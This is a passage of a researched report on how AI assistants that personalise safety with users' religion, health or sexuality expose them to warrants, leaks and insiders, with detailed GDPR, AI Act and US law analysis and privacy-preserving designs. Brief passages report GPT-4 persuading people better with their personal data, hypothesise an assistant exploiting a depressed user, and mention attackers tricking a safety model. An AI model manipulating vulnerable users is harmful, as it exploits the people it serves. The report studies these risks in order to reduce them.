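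In October 2025 Forbes reported on the first known case of American investigators using a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. The investigators suspected a man of running child abuse websites. He had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had typed into ChatGPT, and the investigators asked OpenAI for information about whoever had typed them. The same method could be used for purposes more people would object to, such as identifying someone who had asked about an abortion or a banned religion.

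A court can also prevent a company from deleting data. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users, who had no part in the dispute, had deleted themselves. The order did not cover business customers on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but it still had to store those it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, although removing names from a chat log often fails to make it anonymous. Developers who rely on deleting records after thirty days when they estimate p, the probability of exposure, should allow for orders like this.

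A court may also make the records public. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned an account linked to the killer for violent content, but a second account remained active. The provincial government and victims' families sued OpenAI for negligence. The company asked an American court to keep the killer's conversations sealed, and a judge refused (Lee, 2026, *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*). The public interest in these conversations is unusually strong, so courts may well protect ordinary users better. But lawsuits that blame a company for failing to act on warning signs give it a reason to record more of those signs and keep the records longer.

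### Insiders

People who misuse data from inside an organisation often have permission to open the records. In Finland, prosecutors charged 52 people over the alleged viewing of an injured doctor's data in 2023. According to *Urkittiinko OYSissa vammautuneen lääkärin tietoja uteliaisuudesta vai osana normaalia työskentelyä?* (Pohjola, 2026), nearly all deny the charges, and the dispute is over whether they acted out of curiosity or in the normal course of their work. An access log can record who opened a file and when, but not why. An AI company whose reviewers read flagged conversations would have the same difficulty determining whether a reviewer opened one out of curiosity or for work.

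An insider can also work for a government. In 2019 American prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of looking up private account information for Saudi Arabia. One allegedly accessed the data of more than 6,000 users in 2015, including critics of the Saudi government. An AI company that refuses every official request from a hostile state could still employ someone who secretly gives that state user data.

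### Singling people out and persuading them

The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available app data in 2021 to investigate Jeffrey Burrill, a senior official of the US bishops' conference. The data did not include names, but one phone's movements matched places linked to him, such as his home and workplace. The records indicated that this phone had used Grindr, a gay dating app. Burrill resigned just before The Pillar published its story. *The Washington Post* later reported that a group of conservative Catholics had spent millions of dollars on data to identify priests who used gay dating apps. Grindr's users had accepted advertising in a free app, but few can have expected this use of their data.

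Someone who knows a person's attributes might also use them to persuade that person. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people in the United States had short online debates with another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, gender, ethnicity, education and political affiliation. Participants rated how much they agreed with a claim before and after the debate.

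With this personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with its side by 81% compared with human opponents who lacked the data, though the margin of error was wide, from 26% to 161%. Without the data, GPT-4 was not reliably better than the humans. This suggests that personal data helped, but the evidence is fairly indirect, because one result can be statistically significant and another not even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

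Larger studies have found little or no benefit from personalization. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. Messages tailored to the reader's demographic and political details shifted opinions by 4.8 percentage points, while untailored ones shifted them by 6.2 points. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that tailoring helps. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Personalization added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%.

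Knowing someone's attributes probably makes political arguments only slightly more persuasive on average. These experiments don't measure what someone could do with a person's HIV status or history of self-harm, and no ethics board would approve the most worrying tests. Personal data can also be dangerous because it helps someone choose whom to approach. A fraudster with a list of people who are lonely, ill and in debt doesn't need to be more persuasive than other fraudsters, and a blackmailer needs only to know a person's secret.

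### What a collection of cases can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a harm is possible and give some idea of how bad it can be. The Vastaamo case, for example, proves that criminals will blackmail individual therapy patients. But these cases can't show how often such harms happen, because nobody has counted the sensitive databases that came to no harm or the thefts that went undiscovered. Extortion becomes known because the attacker has to contact the victims. If the Vastaamo attacker had quietly sold the therapy notes instead, the theft might not appear in any list of cases.

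The 12 court cases that *The Washington Post* found pose a similar problem. They are few compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, but they include only cases that reporters found in the United States. To estimate p, a researcher would need to follow a representative set of services for years and discover most of the breaches.

Multiplying the average probability (p) by the average loss (L) understates the expected loss for minorities, and the cases suggest that averaging over time can also understate expected loss. In a stable democracy, a list of people's religions may be fairly secure, and a leak may do little harm. A hostile government would be more likely to seize the list and would do more damage with it.

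Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 a record has a 0.1% chance of exposure and the loss would be 10 units, while in the other year the chance is 50% and the loss would be 10,000 units. The expected loss is about 50 units a year. Multiplying the average chance of exposure (about 0.6%) by the average loss (about 110 units) gives only 0.66, which is too low by a factor of 76. These numbers are invented, but this method would also underestimate the risk for any record that would mainly be dangerous under a different government, and someone who looked only at the ordinary years would see almost no risk.

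### What a label adds to a chat log

Defenders of safety personalization can reply that assistants already hold these facts. If a man has talked to ChatGPT about his boyfriend for a year, a note that he is gay may not seem to add much danger, because anyone who steals his account or obtains a warrant for it can already read the conversations.

When an attacker has already chosen a target, that person's conversations can be as damaging as a sensitive label, and may be worse. A hundred pages about a user's marriage give a blackmailer more material than a label that says "depression". The Vastaamo attacker threatened people with detailed therapy notes, and the compensation for victims in Finland depends on how sensitive those notes were.

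A label matters more to someone looking for every member of a group. Tammes notes that most Dutch Jews had people in their social networks who already knew they were Jewish. That knowledge was scattered among thousands of people, much as the facts in chat logs are scattered among millions of messages. The register put it in one place, with current addresses. According to Croes, the central card index took several months to produce, and the German security police were unwilling to wait, so they ordered municipalities to send them lists.

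Language models have made it much cheaper to search raw logs. If it cost five cents to have a model read one user's history, searching those of 10 million users would cost $500,000. A government could easily afford that, but a curious employee probably couldn't, and might attract attention by trying. In contrast, a search for everyone with a particular label would take seconds and cost almost nothing.

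Searching the logs also produces more mistakes than using labels that users supplied themselves, which would mostly be right. Suppose 300,000 of the 10 million users are gay, and the searcher's model is as accurate as the detector in the sleeping-pill example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It would find 240,000 of them and wrongly flag 970,000 other people, so only about a fifth of its flags would be right. With a specificity of 99%, the share would rise to 71%. A persecutor might not care about mistakes, but one with limited police or money would have far fewer people to investigate by starting from the labels.

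A label may also make it harder for a company to resist a government's demand for data. If a government asks for all Muslim users and the company has a field for religion, it can produce the list at once. If it has only conversations, it would have to analyze them to infer religion, which gives it more grounds to object that the demand is burdensome and the results unreliable. The government could still insist, or take the logs and do the analysis itself.

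The reply therefore holds best for the most powerful adversaries, since a state with a good language model and access to the logs could often recreate the labels. It is much weaker for thieves with little time, curious employees and small groups with little money. The reply also depends on the company keeping the logs. If the company deletes conversations after thirty days but stores what it learned from them in a profile, the label soon becomes the only record of that information.

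## What the law allows, above all Article 9 of the GDPR

In Europe, a company that labels a user as Muslim or depressed needs legal permission to create the label, even if nobody steals or demands it. The GDPR covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU. A company that breaks the GDPR's rules on sensitive data can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

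### The prohibition and the two permissions

Article 9(1) prohibits processing special category data, which includes data about religion, ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. Processing covers almost anything a company can do with data, including collecting, inferring, storing and deleting it. Sex, income and immigration status are not special categories, although some of them can be just as dangerous to reveal.

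To process special category data, a company needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9(2), as ISW Legal's *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* explains. Article 6 lists six legal bases for using any personal data, including consent, a contract with the user and the company's legitimate interests. Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions to the prohibition on processing special category data. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that a company needs both for health data. The British version of Article 9, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, now includes the requirement in its text.

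A contract or a legitimate interest is enough under Article 6, but neither is an exception under Article 9(2). Someone who asks whether a painkiller is safe with kidney disease wants the assistant to take the disease into account, but the request doesn't by itself lift the prohibition. The same problem arises when OpenAI relies on contract and legitimate interest to personalize answers based on a user's health or religion.

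### Explicit consent, and whether it is free

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists the exceptions, several of which, such as legal claims and public archives, are irrelevant to a safety feature. The most promising is explicit consent, which requires the user to agree expressly to a specified use, for example by ticking a box beside a sentence that names the data and the purpose. A user who types "I have kidney disease" discloses a condition but doesn't clearly authorise the company to use that information for any particular purpose.

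Consent must also be freely given, and according to the GDPR's recitals it isn't if a person cannot refuse without detriment. This complicates safety personalization, because people who refuse may get worse protection.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives two examples of withdrawn consent in its 2020 guidelines on consent. In the first, a lifestyle app asks to read a phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and then works less well for a user who withdraws consent, which the EDPB considers a detriment. In the second, a fashion retailer uses shopping data to tailor its discounts, and a customer who withdraws consent gets the ordinary discounts again. The EDPB accepts this because the customer has lost only an extra.

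By this reasoning, consent to a health profile is probably free if people who refuse keep the safety floor and everything else the company can provide without it. In terms of the condition above, they should still get H₀, and the company should make H₀ as low as it can. Consent is not free if the company hides a helpline link from users who won't fill in a health form, because the link doesn't depend on the form. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the Court of Justice allowed a company to charge an appropriate fee, if necessary, for an equivalent service without the data processing, but charging people for protection from harm would be hard to defend.

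Consent has other limits. Someone in a crisis may agree to anything to get an answer. A user also can't consent for the relatives and friends mentioned in an assistant's memories.

### Emergencies, public interest and health care

A company may process special category data to protect someone's vital interests (roughly, their life), but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An unconscious patient qualifies. Most people who type that they want to die could still answer a question about consent, though a severe crisis arguably takes away that capacity. A child too young to consent under national law may count as legally incapable.

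Article 9's vital interests exception applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. Article 6 has a vital interests basis without this requirement, so OpenAI's reliance on vital interests for its alerts about teenagers addresses Article 6 but leaves Article 9 unresolved. The exception would also be a weak justification for keeping profiles of millions of users in case a few of them are ever in danger.

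The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, with specific safeguards. A company can't decide for itself that its feature serves the public. A parliament could authorise suicide detection in chatbots, and Britain has a rule that comes close, but no EU-wide law clearly does. That may be partly why Facebook kept human review of suicidal posts out of the EU.

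The health care exception covers diagnosis and treatment when someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible for the data. A hospital could rely on this exception for an assistant that its doctors supervise. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no such professional responsible for the data, even when the conversation is medical.

### Limits that apply even with an exception

A company that has found a legal basis and an exception must still limit how it uses the data. The rule of purpose limitation prevents it from collecting a diagnosis for medicine warnings and then using it to choose advertisements without a new justification. The rule of data minimisation allows it to use only what it needs for the stated purpose. Given the image experiment by Lei and colleagues, a regulator could reasonably ask why a company that had a list of unwanted content also needed its users' religion.

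Article 25 applies the same idea to default settings, which must limit how much data a company collects, how long it stores the data and who can see it. A memory feature that saves health details unless the user turns it off is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

Before processing special category data on a large scale, a company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment. The company has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and assess the risks to the people concerned. If a high risk remains after safeguards, the company must consult the regulator before it starts processing. The assessment is the closest thing in the GDPR to comparing G with W + p × L, but the company writes it itself and doesn't have to publish it.

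Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Leaving a dose out of one answer probably doesn't reach that threshold, but sending the police to someone's home might. If such a decision uses special category data, Article 22(4) allows it only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Danger to the user's life is therefore not enough on its own to justify a fully automatic emergency call that relies on health data. Having an employee make the decision, as Meta does, avoids this problem, but the employee then reads the user's conversation.

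Article 10 of the GDPR covers criminal records separately. A company may process data about convictions and offences only under official control or if EU or national law authorises it, and the user's consent is not enough by itself. U-SafeBench includes profiles with criminal records, and a European company that built similar profiles from real users' data would need a law that allowed it.

### When a guess counts as sensitive data

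Between 2022 and 2024, the Court of Justice decided three cases about data that reveal a special category only indirectly. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarises all three.

Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law on conflicts of interest. The head of a publicly funded organisation had not filed a declaration of private interests and challenged the ethics commission's decision about this failure. The commission would have published the declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counts as processing special category data, because readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from the name.

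Case C-252/21 arose after Germany's competition authority barred Meta from linking Facebook accounts to what users did on other websites and apps without their consent. Some of those sites and apps concerned health, politics or gay dating. The Court held that collecting and linking such data falls under Article 9 if it can reveal sensitive information, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not Meta was looking for it. If a company collects data in a batch and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole batch under the prohibition.

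C-21/23 began when a German pharmacist sued a competitor who sold pharmacy-only medicines that did not need a prescription through Amazon. The advocate general, who advises the Court, had argued that an order allowed only vague conclusions about the buyer's health. The Court disagreed and held that a name, an address and an order together are health data, even though the buyer might be ordering for someone else.

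Under these judgments, a chatbot's guess about a user's religion is special category data as soon as the system makes it. The company can't defend itself by showing that the guess was wrong or that its engineers didn't intend to profile anyone. A note that a user is "probably Muslim", with a confidence score of 0.6, is still data about that person's religion.

Lawyers disagree about how weak a clue to a sensitive trait can be and still trigger Article 9. Baker McKenzie concludes that the "mere possibility" of an inference is enough, even if nobody is likely to draw it. If so, almost every chat log is special category data, since a first name can suggest ethnicity and a question about fasting can suggest religion. The firm concedes that this creates uncertainty for companies, and warns that even selling halal or kosher products may fall under the prohibition.

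There is a good case for a narrower reading, because all three disputes involved a fairly direct link between the data and the attribute. In the Meta case, the Court left the German court to check whether the data could actually reveal sensitive information, and in the pharmacy case it relied on the likelihood that buyers use the medicines themselves. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users take a middle position. Knowing that someone once visited a place of worship generally isn't enough to trigger Article 9, but sorting users into religious groups is, even if the sorting is wrong. A leaked draft of the Commission's 2025 reforms would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive attribute, but the Commission left this limit out of its published proposal.

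The Court has not said where the lower limit lies. This uncertainty matters a great deal for ordinary chat logs but much less for safety personalization, where the system draws the inference in order to act on it.

### Three designs under these rules

Suppose a user with kidney disease mentions it while asking about a painkiller, and the assistant uses the fact in its answer and then deletes the chat. The assistant has processed health data, so the company needs an exception under Article 9. The clearest solution is to get explicit consent when the user signs up or first asks about health. Without that, under a strict reading, the company would break the law whenever someone mentioned an illness to a general assistant, and few regulators probably want that result.

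The Court avoided a similar result for search engines in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019). Moerel and Storm's *Using special categories of data for training LLMs* explains that search engines could not get consent from everyone named in a news article or check every page in advance. The Court held that the prohibition applied to them only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, so they could deal with sensitive results when someone complained. Moerel and Storm want the same approach for training models on public web pages. Regulators have been stricter and want developers to filter out special category data before training.

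A court might extend this reasoning to what users type, but the analogy is imperfect. Search engines link to facts that others have already published, while an assistant receives them in private. On the other hand, the user with kidney disease wants the assistant to use the fact, while people named in search results often don't want facts about them used. This first design is probably the easiest of the three to defend, but its legal basis is less settled than one might expect for a harmless use.

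If the assistant instead stores the kidney disease for later chats, that is a further purpose, which consent to one answer doesn't cover. The assistant could ask, "Shall I remember your kidney disease so that I can warn you about medicines?" If the user clearly agrees and can easily delete the note later, this would meet much of what the law requires. The company would still need to limit how long it keeps the note and carry out an impact assessment. The audit by Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked, which is much harder to justify for health data.

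The third assistant infers that a user is Muslim and silently hides pictures of the Prophet Muhammad. The user can't consent to an inference they don't know about. Nobody's life is in danger, no law authorises the filter, and it has nothing to do with health care. The company must also tell people how it uses their data, so it can't do this silently. This design is unlawful on almost any reading of Article 9, even if most affected users would have liked the result.

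Letting users choose which pictures to hide solves most of these problems. But on the broadest reading of the three judgments, the choice itself might reveal a user's religion, just as an order for halal food might. The company would be wise to offer the setting to everyone as one of many, and to ask here too for explicit consent, which would at least concern a choice the user was already making.

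### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed text, which the Council of European Dentists (2026) reproduces, would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a company would have to try to avoid special category data, erase any it found, and protect whatever it could not reasonably erase.

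This exception would do little for safety personalization. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, explains in a working paper that the exception should apply only where a company does not aim to process special category data. It could cover a model trained on web pages that happen to mention somebody's illness, but not an assistant that looks for signs of a user's faith to change its answers.

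The Commission also proposed a separate article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI. In April 2026 the Cypriot presidency of the Council suggested dropping it. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026) gives the reasons, including that regulators already accepted legitimate interest in some cases and that the GDPR is meant to be technology-neutral. The same draft limited the Article 9 exception to "incidental and residual" data. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a draft in May went further, so that the exception for AI development would not cover data collected through prompts. That restriction would matter because people tell chatbots sensitive things that they would not publish online.

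The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, under the Irish presidency (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position allows special category data in training data only incidentally, so companies may not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The position also restores the article on legitimate interest as Article 88 bis, with a right to object.

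Two other changes could affect people whose sensitive data a company already holds. Data without names would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in them. But the agents built by Lermen and colleagues identified people from their writing so well that a recipient who can't do so today might be able to in a year. Companies would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to pose a high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. A leak of HIV diagnoses would surely still have to be reported, but the company makes the initial judgement, and unreported breaches make it harder to estimate the probability of exposure.

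Supporters of the changes mostly cite costs and competitiveness. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who expects the changes to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Some businesses wanted more simplification. The Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council has retreated from it.

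The data protection authorities EDPB and EDPS (2026) welcomed the aim of an exception for incidental sensitive data, subject to conditions, but saw no need for a separate article on legitimate interest. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected to the exception as well because it applies to only one technology.

The strongest criticism comes from noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, whose *AI* (2026) calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group objects mainly to Article 88 bis, which it believes would let companies use decades of personal data with almost no limits, as long as some AI is involved. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the article the biggest gift member states have ever given large American technology companies.

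That may overstate the effect, since Cornelißen points out that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. But noyb is right to doubt the safeguards, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures already exist. Objecting may also achieve little once a model has learned from the data, as ztfr.eu notes. For special category data, Article 88 bis would provide only a legal basis under Article 6, and a company would still need an exception under Article 9.

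Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had earlier proposed exempting some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Its vote was therefore hardly a vote for stricter privacy.

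The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero describes a clear split between the two members leading its work on the package. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "real" deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. They must work through more than 1,500 amendments. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft for Parliament would strengthen privacy protections and reverse some of the Commission's changes.

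The Commission also wanted to make automated decisions easier, and AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this. The Council's April draft kept Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The package was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, when *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reported on a trade union institute's study of it. The study concludes that the changes would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have defended their rights by requesting their own data, and Dash and colleagues could audit ChatGPT's memories because its users have the same right to request theirs. The Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse requests that they consider unfounded or excessive. If companies refused many requests this way, people would find it harder to discover what an assistant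 had inferred about them.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems separately from the data they use. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's recitals mention people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people whose situation can make them vulnerable.

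This ban doesn't cover protective features such as a warning about medicines, because they don't exploit anyone. But the same profile could also support unlawful uses. If an assistant used a record of depression and isolation to keep someone talking for hours or to sell them a loan they couldn't repay, it might well break the ban, and the user's consent to the profile would be no defence.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. A voice assistant that guessed a user's ethnicity from their accent would probably be illegal. The ban doesn't cover inferences about health or guesses based on what a user types. Article 9 of the GDPR remains the main obstacle to both.

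The AI Act also permits the use of special category data to detect and correct bias. This permission originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. According to Reed Smith, the Commission proposed a new Article 4a to extend it to all AI systems and models, and to organisations that use them as well as those that build them. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the member states insisted on keeping the requirement that the data be strictly necessary. The amendments received final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and took effect in July.

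A company might use this rule to check whether its assistant refuses Muslim users more often than others. It could not use the same data to personalize their answers, because that would be a different purpose. The company may also struggle to show strict necessity, because Goel and colleagues tested for this kind of difference without knowing any real user's religion. When the Council of the EU adopted the amendments, it recorded a statement of regret that they don't do more to encourage alternatives such as synthetic data.

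### Britain and the United States

Britain kept Article 9 after leaving the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 adds a ready-made public interest condition for protecting people at risk, which EU law lacks. An organisation may process special category data without consent if this is necessary to protect a child, or an adult at risk, from neglect or from physical, mental or emotional harm. It must have a good reason for not obtaining consent, for instance that asking would undermine the protection. The processing must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, and the organisation must have a written policy on how it handles the data.

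An adult counts as at risk only if the organisation has reasonable cause to suspect that they need care and support and can't protect themselves because of those needs. A company could plausibly use this condition to respond to a conversation about suicide. The condition fits less well with scanning everyone's conversations to find such users, because the company has no reason to suspect that most users are at risk. It would not cover a filter based on religion.

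The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 9, and state laws differ widely. Virginia and Colorado require consent before a company processes sensitive data, which includes religion, ethnic origin, some health information and sexual orientation. Virginia also counts immigration status as sensitive, which Article 9 does not.

California instead lets people tell a company to limit how it uses their sensitive information, but only if the company collects it to infer characteristics about a person. A company's intentions can therefore matter a great deal in California, whereas the EU Court of Justice treats them as irrelevant. The Californian right might not cover a memory feature that happened to store a mention of someone's mosque, but it would cover one designed to work out users' religion.

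Maryland has one of the strictest laws. A company there may collect or use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer has asked for, and it may not sell the data at all. Both limits apply even if the consumer consents. A company whose assistant asked Marylanders for their religion to hide certain pictures would have to explain why the assistant couldn't ask which pictures they wanted to avoid instead.

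## Designs that protect users with less identity data

Companies can hold less sensitive data by asking users for preferences instead of identities, deleting identity details after one conversation, leaving them on the user's phone, or collecting answers that are deliberately made unreliable. All of these designs give up some protection.

| Design | What the company holds | What it does badly |
|---|---|---|
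| Content settings | The user's choices, without the reasons | Dangers the user hasn't thought of |
| Safety floor | Nothing about the user | Dangers that differ from person to person |
| Use within one conversation | The fact, until the company deletes the chat | Warnings in later conversations |
| Memory on the user's device | The fact, only while answering | Hiding the fact from people who can open the device |
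| Separate health mode | A health profile, kept apart from other chats | Warnings outside that mode |
| Randomised response | An answer that is often false | Decisions about one person |
| Rewriting tools | A less personal version of the message | Advice that depends on the missing details |

### Settings and written rules

Google's ad settings let people ask for fewer ads about alcohol, gambling, dating, weight loss, or pregnancy and parenting. Someone can limit pregnancy ads without telling Google whether they had a miscarriage or are just tired of the ads.

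An opt-out helps only the people who find it. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that OpenAI turned personalization on by default when it began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. In Europe, the company asks for consent first. The EU's Digital Services Act relies less on users' choices, because it bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with special category data, even if the user consents.

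A setting for a language model can be a paragraph of ordinary text. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a "safety config", a description in the system message of what to allow and forbid. A config for a game developer allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcohol. With this config, when the researchers asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the trained model wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea.

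To create training data, the team sorted risks into eight kinds, such as violence and privacy violations. A config could allow any combination of the eight, so there were 2⁸ = 256 possible configs, which ten templates turned into 2,560 texts. The team paired each risky prompt with some configs that allowed it and some that didn't, then had models write several answers. A scoring rule gave an answer a small penalty for each allowed risk it contained, a medium one for failing to address the request, and a large one for each forbidden risk. The model then learned to prefer answers with lower penalties.

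Zhang and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and make the score negative if the answer violates the config. They then add up the scores, and a refusal adds 0. When they simply gave Llama 3.1 8B the config, 23.7% of its answers were both helpful and permitted. Training raised this to 52.0%. For configs about kinds of risk left out of training, the share rose from 14.7% to 42.8%.

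Helpful answers that broke the config also became more common, rising from 2.0% to 5.2%, and from 2.9% to 8.0% for the held-back risks. Under the scoring, one good answer cancels out one violation, but a user who has asked never to see descriptions of self-harm would probably weigh violations much more heavily.

The team also had people judge answers to 200 specialist-written prompts. They rated 77.0% of the trained model's answers helpful and permitted, and 8.0% helpful but forbidden. The figures were 64.5% and 23.5% for a comparison model that got the config and five examples but no special training. Both models had particular trouble when a config allowed only part of a request.

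This system is meant for organisations, whose safety experts would write the config. The model's developer would review it, and ordinary users would get only the adapted model. Everyone using the publisher's tool would get the same rules, so nobody would have to state their religion. But using a tool built for a religious group can itself suggest a person's religion, as with BetterHelp's Christian counselling service.

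Several later projects build on this idea. *MOSAIC* (2026) uses a separate control code for each safety requirement, so developers can combine them. However, combined rules can conflict. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a model that judges answers against a written config. When one clause banned a kind of content and another allowed it, the model leaned slightly towards allowing it. Users may well write conflicting rules over time, such as "no self-harm" one month and "dark fiction is fine" the next. It would be safer to follow the stricter rule until the user resolves the conflict.

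An assistant can also learn preferences from a user's past choices. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIEL, which helps an agent decide whether to share a user's data with a business such as a restaurant or bank. ARIEL looks for a past decision that settles the new one. If the user gave a bank their full social security number to open an account, they would presumably give the same bank part of it for the same purpose. If no past decision settles the matter, ARIEL asks the user.

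Compared with a language model that used its own judgement based on the same past decisions, ARIEL made up to 40.6% less error, measured by F1 score, in identifying requests that the user would approve. It remained effective with as few as 20 past decisions. It doesn't need anyone's diagnosis or religion, although a long record of refusals to share one kind of fact could suggest what the user is hiding. It also evaluates the type of data requested, so it might approve a request for a refrigerator to store insulin even though this reveals diabetes.

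### The safety floor

If users can turn protections down, there must be some they can't turn off. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposed three tiers of rules. The model's developer must enforce the top tier, which covers content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence. The developer, or a company that builds an app on the model, can add a middle tier based on its own values. Users set the bottom tier.

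No rule can override one from a higher tier, so a user couldn't personalize a model to give advice on making bombs if the developer had ruled this out. The model should mostly refuse requests that break the top tier's rules, but it can respond to requests that break the middle tier's rules with a warning or an offer of support. The top two tiers form a safety floor that a company can apply to every user without knowing anything about them.

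Kirk and colleagues leave open which rules belong in which tier, beyond clearly illegal content. The choice matters to minorities because, in a country that punishes homosexuality, a floor based on national law could stop an assistant from giving a gay man advice on staying safe. A floor based on serious harm to people would fit the purpose better, though companies operating there might not be free to choose it.

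The paper also considers new users, about whom a system knows nothing. The system could group them with similar people, but this would bring back the problem of stereotypes. It could instead let them write a few guiding principles, which requires much less information about who they are.

Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, built a safety floor into a small model called PACT. It first checks each request against a fixed list of critical risks, such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism and encouraging minors to harm themselves. If it finds one, it offers safer guidance and ignores any custom rules. Otherwise it follows the custom rules, which set whether it should comply, guide or refuse for each kind of risk. They also trained PACT to refuse attempts to switch off the floor.

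The team tested PACT on 5,361 requests involving kinds of risk absent from its training, with custom rules that randomly allowed or redirected each request. On a score like that of Zhang and colleagues, but averaged over requests, PACT got 0.557 and the next best model got 0.425. All the advantage came from requests that the rules allowed. On requests that PACT was supposed to redirect, it scored 0.228, lower than any other model in the comparison. So PACT is worse at following rules that tighten its behaviour than rules that loosen it, and someone who wants protection usually needs the tighter rules.

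In the large test, PACT safely answered 99.4% of the requests that the custom rules allowed but the floor forbade. In the set written by specialists, it safely answered only 83.3% of them. The second figure is probably based on about a dozen requests, since only around 7% reached the floor. Si and colleagues also warn that an attacker might trick PACT into misclassifying a request, which would make every later step go wrong.

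### Using a fact once, or keeping it on the device

An assistant can use a fact, such as a user's kidney disease, in one answer without saving it. When a gay man asks how to meet men in a country hostile to gay people, his question already contains what the assistant needs to warn him, so remembering his sexuality adds little.

Temporary chats come close to this design. According to Christakis, they generally keep a conversation out of the user's history, memory and model training, but the company still stores it briefly for security. This is better than a permanent record, but less protective than the word "temporary" suggests. For example, if a user mentions kidney disease in five temporary chats over a year, and the company keeps each for 30 days, it holds that fact for up to 150 days of the year.

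The user also has to mention the disease every time, unless a program like PRISM tells the assistant when to ask.

Another option is to store the memory on the user's own phone or computer. A thief who broke into the company's servers would then find no list of patients, and a government could not get one from the company. The phone could also hide unwanted pictures itself, so the company would never learn the setting. If the main model runs on the company's servers, the phone still has to disclose the user's kidney disease when the user asks about a painkiller, but it can send only that fact from the memory. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests in secure hardware and keeps no data after processing them.

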